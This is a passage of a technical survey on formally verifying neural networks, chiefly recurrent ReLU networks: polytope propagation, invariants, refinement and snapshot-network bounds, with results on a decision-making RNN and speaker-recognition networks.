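| Two ResNets (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 and 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |

The two ResNet benchmarks are harder than a random sample of images would be, because their designers removed images that a simple method could already verify. The VGG16 tasks range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all of them.

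Verification tools still cannot answer many questions at this scale. One 2026 benchmark uses image classifiers trained to be provably robust. The competition's winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness questions about six such networks, and it timed out on 2,994. The benchmark's 60 tasks were deliberately chosen to include many slow or unsolved questions, and the best tool solved 38 of the tasks.

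Image networks are therefore hard to specify, but tools can verify local properties of networks with millions of parameters. The decision-making network has only 78 parameters and 50 free inputs, yet none of the methods that Zhang and colleagues tried could settle all 30 of their test ranges for Property 1 within 100 minutes each. The comparison is not fair, because they limited every method to a single thread on a 2020 machine with a laptop processor, while most of the 2026 tools ran on graphics processors. The competition does not provide a direct comparison either, because its overview of 25 benchmarks lists no recurrent networks, although several of the tools accept them.

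Still, the gap in size is so large that parameter count cannot be what decides difficulty. The competition has an example of its own. On two small vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, α,β-CROWN solved 123 of 200 tasks, a lower share than on the ResNets with millions. (One other tool reported proofs for all 200. The benchmark's designers had removed most images with counterexamples, so this benchmark is a poor test of whether such reports are sound.)

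The size of the input set probably explains part of the difference. For the vision transformers, each pixel may change by up to 1/255, about one step of brightness. In a well-trained network, such a small change should leave many ReLUs on the same side of zero. In the widest ranges for the decision-making network, the strongest permitted evidence is 2.6 times the weakest at each of 50 successive steps. The argument about car images supports the claim that the verification problem is easier to specify, but not that it is easier to compute.

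The first claim also needs qualification, because sets of images can be defined by describing how the images arise. One competition benchmark, from Stony Brook University, connects a generator network, which produces camera images of a vehicle ahead, to a second network that estimates the distance to the vehicle. The generator takes the intended distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. A small range for each of these five inputs defines a set of images exactly, and the property to verify is that the estimated distance stays close to the intended one. Two tools solved 20 of the 21 tasks. A similar benchmark connects a generator to a controller that steers an aircraft on a taxiway, and nine tools solved all 60 tasks.

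These proofs cover the images that the generator can produce, but they don't establish whether a real camera would ever record others. Similarly, the pendulum proofs in the previous section apply to a fitted model of the pendulum. The decision-making network's task is defined by Gaussian evidence, so proofs that use this evidence apply to the task itself. Applying them to a subject watching real dots would require assuming that the Gaussian evidence is a good model of what the subject sees.

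Feed-forward networks can have well-defined inputs too. ACAS Xu, a family of such networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, takes five numbers that describe the positions and motion of two aircraft. Its properties cover whole regions of that input space instead of neighbourhoods of chosen examples, and three tools solved all 186 tasks in 2026. Such properties are easy to write down because the inputs are a few measured quantities with known meanings. Many RNNs in control and neuroscience also have inputs of this kind, but RNNs that process speech or video do not.

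### How many trials the proofs cover

To test Property 1, Zhang and colleagues replaced the open-ended condition "above p" with bounded ranges. For a positive mean c, the range is

[c · 2^(−δ), c · 2^δ]

and for a negative mean it is the mirror image. They used five sizes of c (0.001, 0.032, 0.128, 0.512 and 1.024), both signs, and three widths (δ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7), which gives 5 · 2 · 3 = 30 ranges. At the highest mean, the widest range runs from 1.024/1.625 = 0.63 to 1.024 · 1.625 = 1.66. Property 1 held on 27 of the ranges and failed on the three around +0.001.

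Each proof covers every sequence of 50 values in the range, however unlikely, so it does not depend on the noise's standard deviation of 0.3. With the same weights, the proof for [0.63, 1.66] would also hold if the standard deviation were 0.03 or 3. Zhang and colleagues used the distribution earlier, to generate the training data and to provide the means around which they placed the ranges.

A Gaussian can produce any real number, so no bounded range contains every possible trial, and someone has to decide which trials to leave out even when the distribution is known. The distribution can be used to calculate what proportion of trials a range contains. Zhang and colleagues do not make this calculation, so the figures below are derived from their paper's parameters, assuming the 50 draws are independent.

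| Mean μ | Widest range tested | Chance that one sample is inside | Chance that all 50 are inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.024 | 0.63 to 1.66 | 0.89 | 0.3% |
| 0.512 | 0.32 to 0.83 | 0.60 | below 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.128 | 0.079 to 0.21 | 0.17 | below 10⁻³⁸ |
| 0.032 | 0.020 to 0.052 | 0.04 | below 10⁻⁶⁸ |

The proof applies to only about three in a thousand of even the easiest trials. Each sample falls inside the range with probability 0.89, but the proof requires all 50 samples to fall inside it, and 0.89^50 is about 0.003. For smaller means the coverage is practically zero, because the ranges shrink in proportion to the mean while the noise stays the same. Combining neighbouring ranges does not help much. For example, a trial with one sample at 0.4 and another at 1.2 lies in neither of the top two ranges.

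The network may well choose correctly on nearly all the trials that the proofs leave out, but the proofs don't establish this. For image classifiers, the share of inputs that proofs cover is presumably tiny, but it is unknown because nobody has a formula for the distribution of real images. Here the input distribution is known, so anyone can compute the share and see what a better input set would have to look like.

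At the highest mean, wider ranges would cover more trials. In 90% of trials there, all 50 samples fall between 0.10 and 1.95. These values are all positive, so a single proof of Property 1 could in principle cover those trials. However, this range is 1.8 times as wide as the widest one tested, and the verifier would have to handle the additional states. Covering 99% of trials requires a range extending about 1.12 on either side of the mean, from −0.09 to 2.14. Property 1 no longer applies to that range because it includes negative evidence.

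At lower means, the trouble lies with the property itself. Property 1 assumes that all the evidence points the same way, which is rare once the noise is larger than the mean:

| Mean μ | Trials with all 50 samples positive | Average number of negative samples | Trials with a positive average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.024 | 98% | 0.02 | over 99.9% |
| 0.512 | 11% | 2.2 | over 99.9% |
| 0.256 | 0.002% | 9.8 | over 99.9% |
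| 0.128 | below 0.000001% | 16.7 | 99.9% |
| 0.032 | below 0.000001% | 22.9 | 77% |

Property 2 adds the trials with exactly one opposing sample, which make up another 24% at a mean of 0.512. Even with thresholds very close to zero, the two properties together would cover about a third of the trials at that mean. At a mean of 0.128, a typical trial has about 17 opposing samples, so neither property applies to it.

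The last column shows why a condition on the average fits the task better. Averaging 50 draws reduces the standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.3/√50, or about 0.042, so the average lies within 0.11 of μ in 99% of trials. Separate limits on each sample would have to be ±1.12 to cover the same share of trials. A verifier could also require both, with every sample within 1.12 of μ and the average within 0.11. Each condition excludes 1% of trials, so at least 98% satisfy both. Because the input distribution is known, an ordinary proof that the network chooses correctly on this set would guarantee that it is right on at least 98% of trials at that value of μ.

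The drawback of a condition on the average is that it links the steps. With separate ranges, the evidence at step 40 can take any permitted value regardless of what came before, so a verifier can compute the states reachable at each step from those at the previous step alone. A limit on the average makes the values still possible at step 40 depend on the sum so far. This is a small change for the mixed-integer encoding of the previous section, because the whole unrolled network is a single problem and the limit adds only two linear constraints to it, though the problem still contains the 700 ReLUs.

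A step-by-step method would have to track the running total as an eighth coordinate alongside the seven hidden units. The total is a linear function of the inputs, so a polytope can represent it exactly, but polytope operations tend to need much more computation as dimensions are added. The total also grows at every step when the evidence is positive, so no fixed upper limit on it is inductive, and an invariant relating the hidden state to the total would have to allow for that growth. The 50 stimulus steps would still apply the same update, but the sets of states would no longer stabilize as a simple invariant requires.

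## Verifying the decision-making network over 100 steps

Zhang and colleagues' tests limit each sample of evidence separately, so their method needs no running total. They first train the network to favour ReLUs that stay on one side of zero, then pass polytopes through it exactly, one step at a time. When there are too many polytopes, they either merge them or look for an invariant.

### Training for stable ReLUs

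Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) developed the training method for image classifiers in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. Setting many weights to zero gives the solver fewer variables, and keeping ReLU inputs on one side of zero gives it fewer cases to consider.

To keep ReLUs stable, they add a penalty to the training loss. For a ReLU whose input has computed bounds l and u, the penalty is

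−tanh(1 + u·l)

The product u·l is positive if both bounds have the same sign and negative if the range crosses zero. With bounds of 1 and 2 the penalty is about −1, and with bounds of −1 and 2 it is about +0.76. Training adjusts the weights using the slope of the loss, so it can gradually reduce this smooth penalty but not a plain count of unstable ReLUs.

Stable ReLUs also tighten the bounds, because the improved interval arithmetic from the first section can trace bounds back through earlier layers only where ReLUs are always active. On classifiers of handwritten digits, the error of this method grew with depth. It overestimated the number of unstable ReLUs by less than 0.4% in the first two layers and by up to 36.8% in the third, where plain interval arithmetic was off by 128.5%.

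For image classifiers, an exact solver given an hour per image could prove robustness for only 19% of the digit images it tried. After the changes that make weights sparse, it proved 89% with two minutes per image. The stability penalty then made verification another 4 to 13 times faster and reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Colour photographs were harder. In the most difficult setting, the share proved robust rose from 7% to 20%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 50.7% to 40.5%.

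Zhang and colleagues adapted this method to their RNN and obtained the seven-unit network. Their conference paper gives no verification results for a network trained without it, so readers can't tell how much of the later success comes from this training.

In this task, at least one ReLU must change sides over the full range of evidence, positive and negative. Otherwise the output would be a linear function of the evidence and could not level off at −1 and +1. Within a range of one sign, every ReLU could in principle be stable, and verifying 100 steps would then be no harder than verifying a linear function.

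### Passing a polytope through one step

A union of polytopes can describe the reachable set of a ReLU network exactly. To take one polytope through one step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It encodes the polytope, the permitted inputs and the update as a mixed-integer program, and IBM's CPLEX solver lists every activation pattern that can actually occur.
2. For each pattern, it adds inequalities that fix the side of every ReLU. These cut one piece out of the polytope.
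3. The update is linear on that piece, so the algorithm finds the piece's corners and maps each of them.
4. It converts the mapped corners back into inequalities for the next step.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two units, a and b, and one input x:

a′ = ReLU(0.1a + 0.2b + 0.2x − 0.2)

b′ = ReLU(0.3a − 0.4b − 0.1x + 0.5)

At the start, a lies in [0.1, 0.2], b in [1.0, 1.2] and x in [−1, 1]. Call the two ReLU inputs p and q. Interval arithmetic puts p in [−0.19, 0.26] and q in [−0.05, 0.26], so both ReLUs are unstable and there are four patterns to consider. But in the combination p + 2q the input x cancels:

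p + 2q = 0.7a − 0.6b + 0.8

This is at least 0.07 − 0.72 + 0.8 = 0.15, so p and q cannot both be negative, and only three patterns are possible.

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | States after the step |
|---|---|---|
| active | active | a polygon on which a′ + 2b′ lies between 0.15 and 0.34 |
| inactive | active | a segment: a′ = 0, b′ from 0.075 to 0.26 |
| active | inactive | a segment: b′ = 0, a′ from 0.15 to 0.26 |
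| inactive | inactive | none |

Interval arithmetic would return the whole square from 0 to 0.26 in both directions, including (0, 0), which the network cannot reach from here.

Two of the three pieces are flat, because an inactive ReLU sets its coordinate to zero. Standard geometry libraries handle flat shapes badly, so the implementation first projects them into a space of fewer dimensions. Step 4 is another weak point, because no known method converts between a shape's faces and its corners in polynomial time, as Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks*. A seven-dimensional cube has 14 faces and 128 corners, and other shapes have many more faces than corners.

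All the pieces go on to the next step, where each can split again. If every polytope split into three at each of the 50 stimulus steps, there would be about 7 × 10²³ at the end. Zhang and colleagues avoid some of this work with interval arithmetic. For each polytope, they quickly compute a box that contains all the outputs it can lead to, and they drop the polytope if the whole box is safe.

### Merging polytopes and undoing the merge

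When interval arithmetic doesn't remove enough polytopes, the algorithm merges some of them by replacing a group with its convex hull, the smallest polytope that contains them all. Finding which polytopes are close together would take too long, so the algorithm groups the pieces that came from the same polytope one step earlier. These pieces are connected, so they can't be very far apart.

Merging adds states that cannot occur. In the two-unit example, (0, 0.26) and (0.26, 0) are both reachable, so the hull also contains their midpoint, (0.13, 0.13). Both units are active there, and a′ + 2b′ is 0.39. When both units are active, a′ + 2b′ can be at most 0.34, so the network never reaches this state.

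The algorithm starts merging polytopes once their number passes a threshold, which was 50 in the experiments, and records the exact pieces that went into each hull. If a hull leads only to safe outputs, all its pieces are safe. If it leads only to unsafe outputs, the property is false, because the hull contains states that do occur as well as the extra states added by merging.

If a hull leads to both kinds of output, the result is inconclusive. The algorithm then returns to the step where it merged the exact polytopes and propagates them individually until it reaches the threshold again. This technique, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, is standard in software verification. It always terminates, because each round undoes at least one merge and the number of exact polytopes is finite. But that number can be exponential, so the guarantee is of little practical use over 100 steps.

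### Growing a polytope until it maps into itself

Merging reduces the number of polytopes, but the algorithm still has to go through all 100 steps. An invariant can end the computation early. If one step maps a polytope into itself, the states in it stay there as long as the input condition lasts.

To find such a polytope, Zhang and colleagues start from a reachable one and compute its image after one step. If part of the image lies outside the polytope, they move the polytope's faces outwards to include it and try again. For example, if one face is a ≤ 3 and the image has a corner at a = 3.4, the face becomes a ≤ 3.4. This takes less computation than finding a convex hull, because the faces keep their directions. They also intersect the result with a box to keep it bounded. If the growing polytope becomes unsafe, they abandon the attempt, take one exact step and try again from there.

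The algorithm looks for separate invariants in the stimulus and response phases. Whether a state in the stimulus phase is safe depends on the decision that follows, so the algorithm uses interval arithmetic to estimate the outcome of the response phase for a candidate invariant.

### One check for each mode

A single unit shows what an invariant can save. Take the leaky integrator

s′ = ReLU(0.9s + x)

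which adds up its input but loses a tenth of its state at each step. Suppose x lies in [0, 1] during the stimulus and is 0 during the response, and s starts at 0.

If s is in [0, 10], the next state in the stimulus mode is at least 0 and at most 0.9 · 10 + 1 = 10. The interval maps into itself, so this one check proves that s stays at or below 10 for any number of stimulus steps. In the response mode, [0, 10] maps to [0, 9], which is inside [0, 10], so a second check covers any number of response steps. These two checks replace the 100 copies of the network that unrolling would need. The method needs one check per mode, so if the input condition changed at every step, it would need as many checks as unrolling needs copies.

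The proof loses little precision here, because after 50 stimulus steps the state can really get as high as 9.95. For other weights the loss is larger:

| Weight on the old state | Highest state after 50 steps | Smallest interval from 0 that maps into itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | [0, 2] |
| 0.9 | 9.95 | [0, 10] |
| 0.99 | 39.5 | [0, 100] |
| 1 | 50 | none |

With a weight of 0.99, the unit stays below 60 throughout the stimulus, but no interval of this kind proves it. The unit in the last row is a perfect integrator, s′ = ReLU(s + x). It maps [0, b] to [0, b + 1] for every b, so no bounded interval works, and a verifier has to unroll the network or use an invariant that includes the time step, such as s ≤ t. This is a problem for the random-dot task, because in the classical theory subjects add up the evidence.

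Nor is the leaky integrator a good model of a subject who has to keep an answer ready. With x = 0, its state shrinks from 9.95 to 0.05 over the 50 response steps. A unit can both remember and have an invariant if it saturates:

s′ = 10 − ReLU(10 − s − x)

This unit adds its inputs exactly until the total reaches 10, then stops. The interval [0, 10] maps into itself in both modes. Proving a decision also requires a lower bound on the state s. If the evidence lies in [0.5, 1], s is at least 5 after ten steps. From then on, [5, 10] maps into itself, first with the evidence and then with x = 0. Unrolling ten steps exactly and checking this interval once in each mode therefore proves that s is at least 5 at the end of the trial.

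Finding the interval can be harder than checking it. For the leaky integrator, growing the interval from [0, 1] gives [0, 1.9], then [0, 2.71], and so on. The upper end approaches 10 but never reaches it, although any guess of 10 or more would have worked at once. Hosseini and colleagues collect reachable states step by step, and their method would not stop on this unit either. Zhang and colleagues mention an alternative operation, widening, which drops inequalities to guarantee that the process ends. Here it could drop the upper limit and leave only s ≥ 0, which is a true invariant but proves nothing useful. For the saturating unit, the growth stops at [0, 10] after nine enlargements.

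### Results for Property 1

Property 1 requires the correct decision when all 50 samples lie in a range of one sign. Zhang and colleagues ran five methods on the 30 ranges, with one thread and a limit of 100 minutes per range. Their own three were polytope propagation with interval arithmetic, the same method with refinement, and the same method with invariants. The other two came from NNV, a MATLAB toolbox that represents reachable sets as star sets, which do not list the faces of a polytope. NNV's exact version splits sets as polytope propagation does, and its approximate version encloses the sets in boxes when there are too many sets.

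They call a range simple if interval arithmetic alone can settle it. The other ranges are split by the sign of the evidence.

| Ranges solved | Propagation | With refinement | With invariants | Exact star sets | Approximate star sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (19) | 19 | 19 | 19 | 16 | 19 |
| Hard, positive (8) | 4 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Hard, negative (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| All (30), as published | 23 | 25 | 27 | 19 | 25 |

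The column for refinement adds up to 26, although the published total is 25. The published average times fit either number.

These are the average times in seconds. A timeout counts as 6,000.

| Average time | Propagation | With refinement | With invariants | Exact star sets | Approximate star sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 947.6 | 21.8 |
| Hard, positive | 3,105.0 | 2,216.6 | 1,133.9 | 6,000 | 449.4 |
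| Hard, negative | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Depth was hardly an obstacle on 19 of the 30 ranges. Interval arithmetic handled 100 steps in a fraction of a second, so its bounds cannot have grown as they do in the first section's doubling example. Training for stable ReLUs may be the reason, but this is a guess without a comparison network.

Invariants settled four ranges that propagation alone did not, all with positive evidence. This modest gain comes directly from having few modes. Refinement, which doesn't use the modes, gained two or three. The paper doesn't report whether the successful invariants were in the stimulus phase or the response phase. This matters because even a perfect integrator has an invariant once the evidence stops, and a network that has settled on an answer should have one too.

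Together, the invariant method and exact star sets would settle all 30 ranges. They fail on different ranges and for different reasons.

Zhang and colleagues found that the number of polytopes grew very rapidly on the eight hard positive ranges. The exact star-set method splits sets in the same way and timed out on all eight. The approximate version always finished, in under eight minutes on average, but its boxes were too coarse to settle five of them. Invariants worked best on these ranges because a polytope inside a safe invariant needs no further propagation.

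On the hard negative ranges, the polytopes became too complicated. The number of faces reached about 10⁵ within the first 15 steps. Some of this growth would happen even if no polytope ever split. Suppose all seven units stay active. Each step brings a new sample of evidence, which stretches the polytope in a new direction, and after n such stretches a seven-dimensional polytope can have

2 · n! / (6! (n − 6)!)

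faces. That is 10,010 after 15 steps and about 32 million after 50. The observed number is ten times higher, so cuts made by ReLUs probably contribute as well. A star set avoids the problem because it only stores one variable for each sample and the limits on it. The exact star-set method needed half a second for each of these ranges, which suggests that few ReLUs changed sides.

Eight of the 15 positive ranges were hard, but only three of the 15 negative ones were, so the network behaves quite differently for evidence of equal strength and opposite sign. The task is symmetric, but the training, as described, does not force the weights to be symmetric. No one could have predicted this difference from the number of units and steps alone.

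Combining the two approaches is difficult. To check that a set maps into itself, NNV has to convert its star sets back into ordinary polytopes, which brings back the faces. Merging is also difficult because convex hulls of star sets take a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues also tried combining refinement with invariants and found that this often made things worse, because a merged polytope starts out larger and is more likely to reach the unsafe region as it grows.

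They also tried SPACER, a model checker in the Z3 solver. It works backwards from the bad states and generalises what it finds by symbolic reasoning. SPACER solved variants of Property 1 but took over 20 hours, mainly because it uses exact arithmetic, in which numbers get longer with each multiplication. A product of 100 weights with seven digits each can have 700 digits. Exact arithmetic also means that SPACER's proofs do not depend on rounding, unlike the results of the faster numerical methods.

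### Results for Property 2

Property 2 requires the network to follow 49 samples against a single opposing one. Zhang and colleagues tried two methods on 48 cases:

| | With invariants | Exact star sets |
|---|---|---|
| Cases solved | 23 | 29 |
| Average time on solved cases | 804.3 s | 29.6 s |
| Average time on all cases | 3,510.4 s | 2,392.9 s |
| Cases that only this method solved, as published | 4 | 4 |

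The last row cannot be right. Cases that both methods solved count towards both totals, so if star sets solved 29 cases and the invariant method solved 23, star sets must have six more cases that the other method did not solve. The totals agree with the times. For the invariant method, 23 cases at 804.3 seconds and 25 timeouts at 6,000 seconds give an average of 3,510.4 seconds, and the same calculation works for the 29. So the error is in the 4 for star sets, which has to be at least 6. If the 4 for invariants is correct, the number for star sets is 10, and the two methods together solved 33 of the 48 cases.

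The opposing sample disturbs the state, and the resulting cases mix the two difficulties from Property 1. The numbers of polytopes and faces both grow, and no group of cases clearly suits one method any longer. Zhang and colleagues leave this problem open.

The results do not settle the scientific question behind Property 2 either. The conference paper reports how many cases were solved, but not how many were proofs and how many were counterexamples. The opposing sample was also always among the first four of 50. This placement is good for detecting whether an early burst fixes the decision permanently, but poor for detecting whether the network gives too much weight to recent evidence. In a leaky integrator with a weight of 0.9, the first sample has only 0.6% of the influence of the last one by the end of the stimulus, so an opposing sample there would almost never change the decision.

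### Later work on similar networks

No later study appears to have repeated these experiments on the random-dot task. The closest successor is the 2024 method by Liang and colleagues, which also propagates polyhedra, simplifies those with too many corners, and refines when a simplification produces a false alarm. When a property fails, the method also uses random sampling to estimate the share of permitted inputs that satisfy it. On one of their networks, simplifying polyhedra and discarding those of lower dimension together reduced the time from around 14 seconds to just over one. Their tests use short sequences, such as three inputs of two numbers each, so they don't show how the method would perform over 100 steps. In the two-unit example above, discarding lower-dimensional polyhedra would remove both segments and with them some reachable states, so a sound proof would have to cover those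 states in another way.

Research on exact reachable sets has continued too. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, compute them for ReLU networks in a control loop with a different representation, the hybrid zonotope. (This is a separate group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.)

Neuroscientists have mostly studied trained RNNs by searching numerically for slow points, states at which the network hardly changes, and building a linear approximation of the network around each one. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) criticises this practice because researchers choose the threshold for "slow" subjectively and the linear approximations hold only locally. An invariant polytope avoids both problems because it covers a whole region of states and every permitted input. But it only shows that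 the network stays in that region, and neuroscientists usually want to know how the network computes its answer.

A proof also applies to only one set of weights. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) compares 3,400 RNNs trained on four neuroscience tasks and finds that larger networks trained on the same task differed less in behaviour, dynamics and weights. Training for verification, however, made the decision-making network smaller. If small networks vary more, a result about how one of them weighs evidence is weaker support for a claim about the task in general, and a researcher would have to verify many of them. This would be easy for the 19 simple ranges, at 0.2 seconds each, but the eight hard positive ranges took the invariant method about two and a half hours for one network.

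## Speaker-recognition networks: an invariant in place of unrolling

The perfect integrator in the previous section satisfies the bound s ≤ t, which rises with the time step. Jacoby and colleagues base their verification method on bounds of this kind. The method replaces the many copies in an unrolled RNN with a single copy. They tested it on networks that recognise speakers by their voices.

### The snapshot network

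Jacoby and colleagues cut the link between each step and the one before it, which leaves a feed-forward network that they call the snapshot network. It differs from the RNN in two ways:

- Each memory unit, which stores one hidden value from the previous step, becomes an ordinary input m with the same outgoing weights as before.
- Time becomes one more input, t, which appears only in the constraints.

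The snapshot network has one more neuron than the RNN, whatever the horizon.

With no limits on m, the network could start from any memory. The verifier therefore adds an invariant that bounds each memory value as a function of t. A solver then searches for a permitted input, a time between 1 and T, and memory values within the bounds that together produce a bad output. If there are none, the property holds at every step up to T, because the bounds include every value the RNN can store. If the solver finds such a combination, the result is inconclusive, because the RNN may never store those values at that time.

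Take the toy network from the first section, hₜ = ReLU(hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), with every input between −3 and 3. Can the output reach 16 within five steps? The snapshot network computes ReLU(m + x), and the constraints are

−3 ≤ x ≤ 3

1 ≤ t ≤ 5

m ≤ 3(t − 1)

The memory is largest at t = 5, where it is at most 12, so the output is at most 15 and the answer is no. Unrolling would give the solver five ReLUs instead of one. The solver treats t as a real number, so it also considers times such as 2.5. This can make a proof fail but cannot produce a false proof.

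### Proving the bound

The proof is sound only if the memory m is at most 3(t−1) at every step t. This holds at t = 1, because the memory starts at 0. If it holds at step t, then m + x ≤ 3(t−1) + 3 = 3t, so the unit's new value, ReLU(m + x), is also at most 3t. That value becomes the memory for step t+1, so the bound holds there too.

The verifier automates this argument with the same snapshot network. The solver searches for values of x, t and m that satisfy the constraints but make ReLU(m + x) greater than 3t. Both checks are thus ordinary feed-forward queries that an existing tool can answer. Jacoby and colleagues used Marabou.

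### Searching for a bound

Someone still has to come up with 3(t−1). The method searches only for bounds of the form

α(t − 1) ≤ m ≤ β(t − 1)

because most feed-forward verifiers accept linear constraints. With one memory unit, a binary search finds the upper slope β. If the candidate is not an invariant, the slope is too low. If it is an invariant but doesn't prove the property, the slope is too high. This is how the search runs on the toy network, starting from slopes between −16 and 16:

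| Slope tried | Invariant? | Highest output allowed at step 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | – | raise the slope |
| 8 | yes | 35 | lower the slope |
| 4 | yes | 19 | lower the slope |
| 2 | no | – | raise the slope |
| 3 | yes | 15 | property proved |

Any slope from 3 up to just under 3.25 would have worked. If the threshold were 15, the property would be false, and the search would approach 3 and stop without an answer. The search cannot distinguish a false property from one that needs a better bound.

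When a layer has several memory units, their slopes depend on each other. Jacoby and colleagues illustrate this with two units that start at 0 and run for three steps:

a′ = ReLU(a + b − x)

b′ = ReLU(b − a + x)

If b were always 0, a slope of 8 would do for a, because 8(t−1) + 3 is at most 8t. But b can grow by 3 per step, so it needs a slope of 3. The value of a at the third step could then be as high as 16 + 6 + 3 = 25, above the 24 that its slope allows, and a needs a slope of 9. (The paper gives b a slope of only 2. That is too low for an invariant, and over three steps it would not break the bound on a.)

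The method therefore chooses all the slopes in a layer together by solving a mixed-integer program that minimises the gaps between upper and lower slopes. The solver either returns a valid invariant or reports that none of this form exists. If the invariant is too weak to prove the property, the method adds constraints that force tighter slopes and solves the program again. With several recurrent layers, it uses the bounds on earlier layers to find those on later ones.

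This program has constraints for every time step, so this part of the method grows with the horizon. But each program covers only one layer, and Jacoby and colleagues report that solving it was never the bottleneck. For very long horizons, they suggest encoding only some of the steps and relying on the separate invariant check to catch mistakes.

### Results on speaker recognition

Jacoby and colleagues trained six networks on VCTK, a dataset of recorded English speech. Each network reads 40 numbers per time step and has one or two recurrent layers with two to eight memory units each. These are followed by five ordinary layers of 32 units and an output layer that scores 20 possible speakers. The networks have about 220 neurons, few of which have memory.

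The tests used 25 random input vectors, each repeated at every time step. The speaker the network scores highest on the unaltered sequence was treated as correct. The property was that this speaker still scores higher than the runner-up at the last step if each input number changes by at most 0.01 at each step. With horizons from 2 to 20, this made 6 · 25 · 19 = 2,850 queries. A proof rules out a switch to the runner-up, but not to any of the other 18 speakers.

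The RnnVerify tool finished every query, with a median time of 5.39 seconds and a maximum of 5,701 seconds. It proved 1,919 properties (67%) and left 931 undecided. The table shows how many of the 25 properties it proved at four of the horizons, and the total over all 19.

| Memory units | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | All horizons (of 475) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
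| 2 + 2 (two layers) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 | 336 |
| 4 + 2 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 | 329 |
| 4 + 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 240 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 64 |

The overall figure is 67%, but the success rate falls steeply as the networks get larger. Half of all the proofs come from the two networks with two units per layer. For the network with eight memory units, one more than in the previous section's decision-making network, the method proved only 5 of 25 properties at three steps and 2 of 25 at every longer horizon.

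Run times alone are a misleading measure of how the method scales. On the 4 + 4 network, the average time fell from 42 seconds at four steps, where the tool proved everything, to 3 seconds at seven steps, where it proved 9 of 25. The tool probably stops quickly when no good bound exists.

To compare the method with unrolling, Jacoby and colleagues trained a smaller network that RNSVerify, the unrolling tool from 2019, could process. RnnVerify and RNSVerify both proved every property in this comparison, but RNSVerify slowed down far more as the number of time steps grew. In a separate test with 180 steps, RnnVerify took 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had produced no answer after 24 hours. However, unrolling is exact and would eventually settle every query, including those where RnnVerify returns no answer. Later unrolling methods, which propagate bounds before solving, would probably narrow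 the gap in speed.

### What separate bounds lose

The two-unit example shows why some proofs may have failed. With slopes of 9 and 3, the invariant allows a to reach 27 after three steps, but the true maximum of a is 9. Negative inputs raise a and positive inputs raise b, so the two can't both grow at their maximum rates. Separate bounds on a and b don't capture this relation.

Plain interval arithmetic makes the same mistake but gives a tighter upper bound, 18 instead of 27. In a single recurrent layer whose inputs have separate ranges, interval arithmetic is never looser than an invariant of this form. Both start from the same memory values. If the interval at one step lies inside the invariant's range, the interval at the next step does too, because a smaller range going in gives a smaller range coming out.

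A verifier could therefore carry intervals through all the steps of such a layer, which takes almost no computation for eight units, and give the solver only the last copy of the network. For single-layer networks, the invariant's advantage over unrolling seems to come mostly from approximating the memory instead of encoding it exactly. Unlike these intervals, the invariant also works when the number of steps isn't fixed.

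Restricting the invariant to linear bounds causes a further loss of precision. Jacoby and colleagues give an example with a second recurrent layer, where a single unit sums the outputs of the toy network. After five steps its output can reach 3 + 6 + 9 + 12 + 15 = 45, and the property to prove is that it stays below 60. They propose the bound 9(t−1) on the unit's memory, which holds at all five steps but is not inductive. At step 4 it allows a memory of 27, to which the first unit can add 12, and the sum of 39 exceeds the 36 allowed at step 5. To pass this check for the first four steps, a linear bound needs a slope of at least 12, but that allows an output of 12 · 4 + 15 = 63 at step 5, so the proof fails. The bound 3t(t−1)/2 is inductive and exact, but it isn't linear. Interval arithmetic over five steps gives exactly 45.

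Units that level off have the opposite problem. The leaky integrator s′ = ReLU(0.9s + x), with x in [0, 1], never exceeds 10. The lowest slope that passes the check is 1, because the first step can bring the state to 1, so after 50 steps the bound is 50. Jacoby and colleagues say their tool proved less at longer horizons because the bounds kept rising while the neurons' values typically did not. Adding a constant to the template would help here, since m ≤ 10 is an invariant. The polytope invariants that Zhang and colleagues look for within a mode suit such units better than bounds that grow with time, which suit units that accumulate.

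### The same condition at every step

In its basic form, the method also requires the same input condition at every step. The snapshot network has one set of inputs for all times, so it cannot express a condition on the seventh input alone. This is probably why each test sequence repeated one vector. In a real recording every frame is different, so checking robustness around it requires a different small range at each step. A single range wide enough to cover all the frames would usually be far too wide for a proof.

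An appendix relaxes the requirement. Input bounds may be linear in time, such as 4t ≤ x ≤ 5t, and the output condition may concern one particular step. Extra neurons can encode piecewise-linear conditions as well, which would be enough for the schedule of the random-dot task. Its response signal is 0 up to step 60 and 1 from step 61, and the expression

ReLU(t − 60) − ReLU(t − 61)

has exactly these values at whole time steps. But the bound on each unit would still be a single straight line over all 110 steps. If a unit's state stays near zero until the response begins and then jumps, a separate bound for each mode would fit much better.

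### Why no method can handle every unbounded horizon

The invariant also proves that the toy network's output is at most 3t after t steps, for any t. No algorithm can settle such questions for every RNN, because a recurrent network with a fixed number of units can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. Siegelmann and Sontag (1991) showed this in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets*. Their units use the function σ, which limits its input to the range from 0 to 1. Two ReLUs can compute σ(x) as ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

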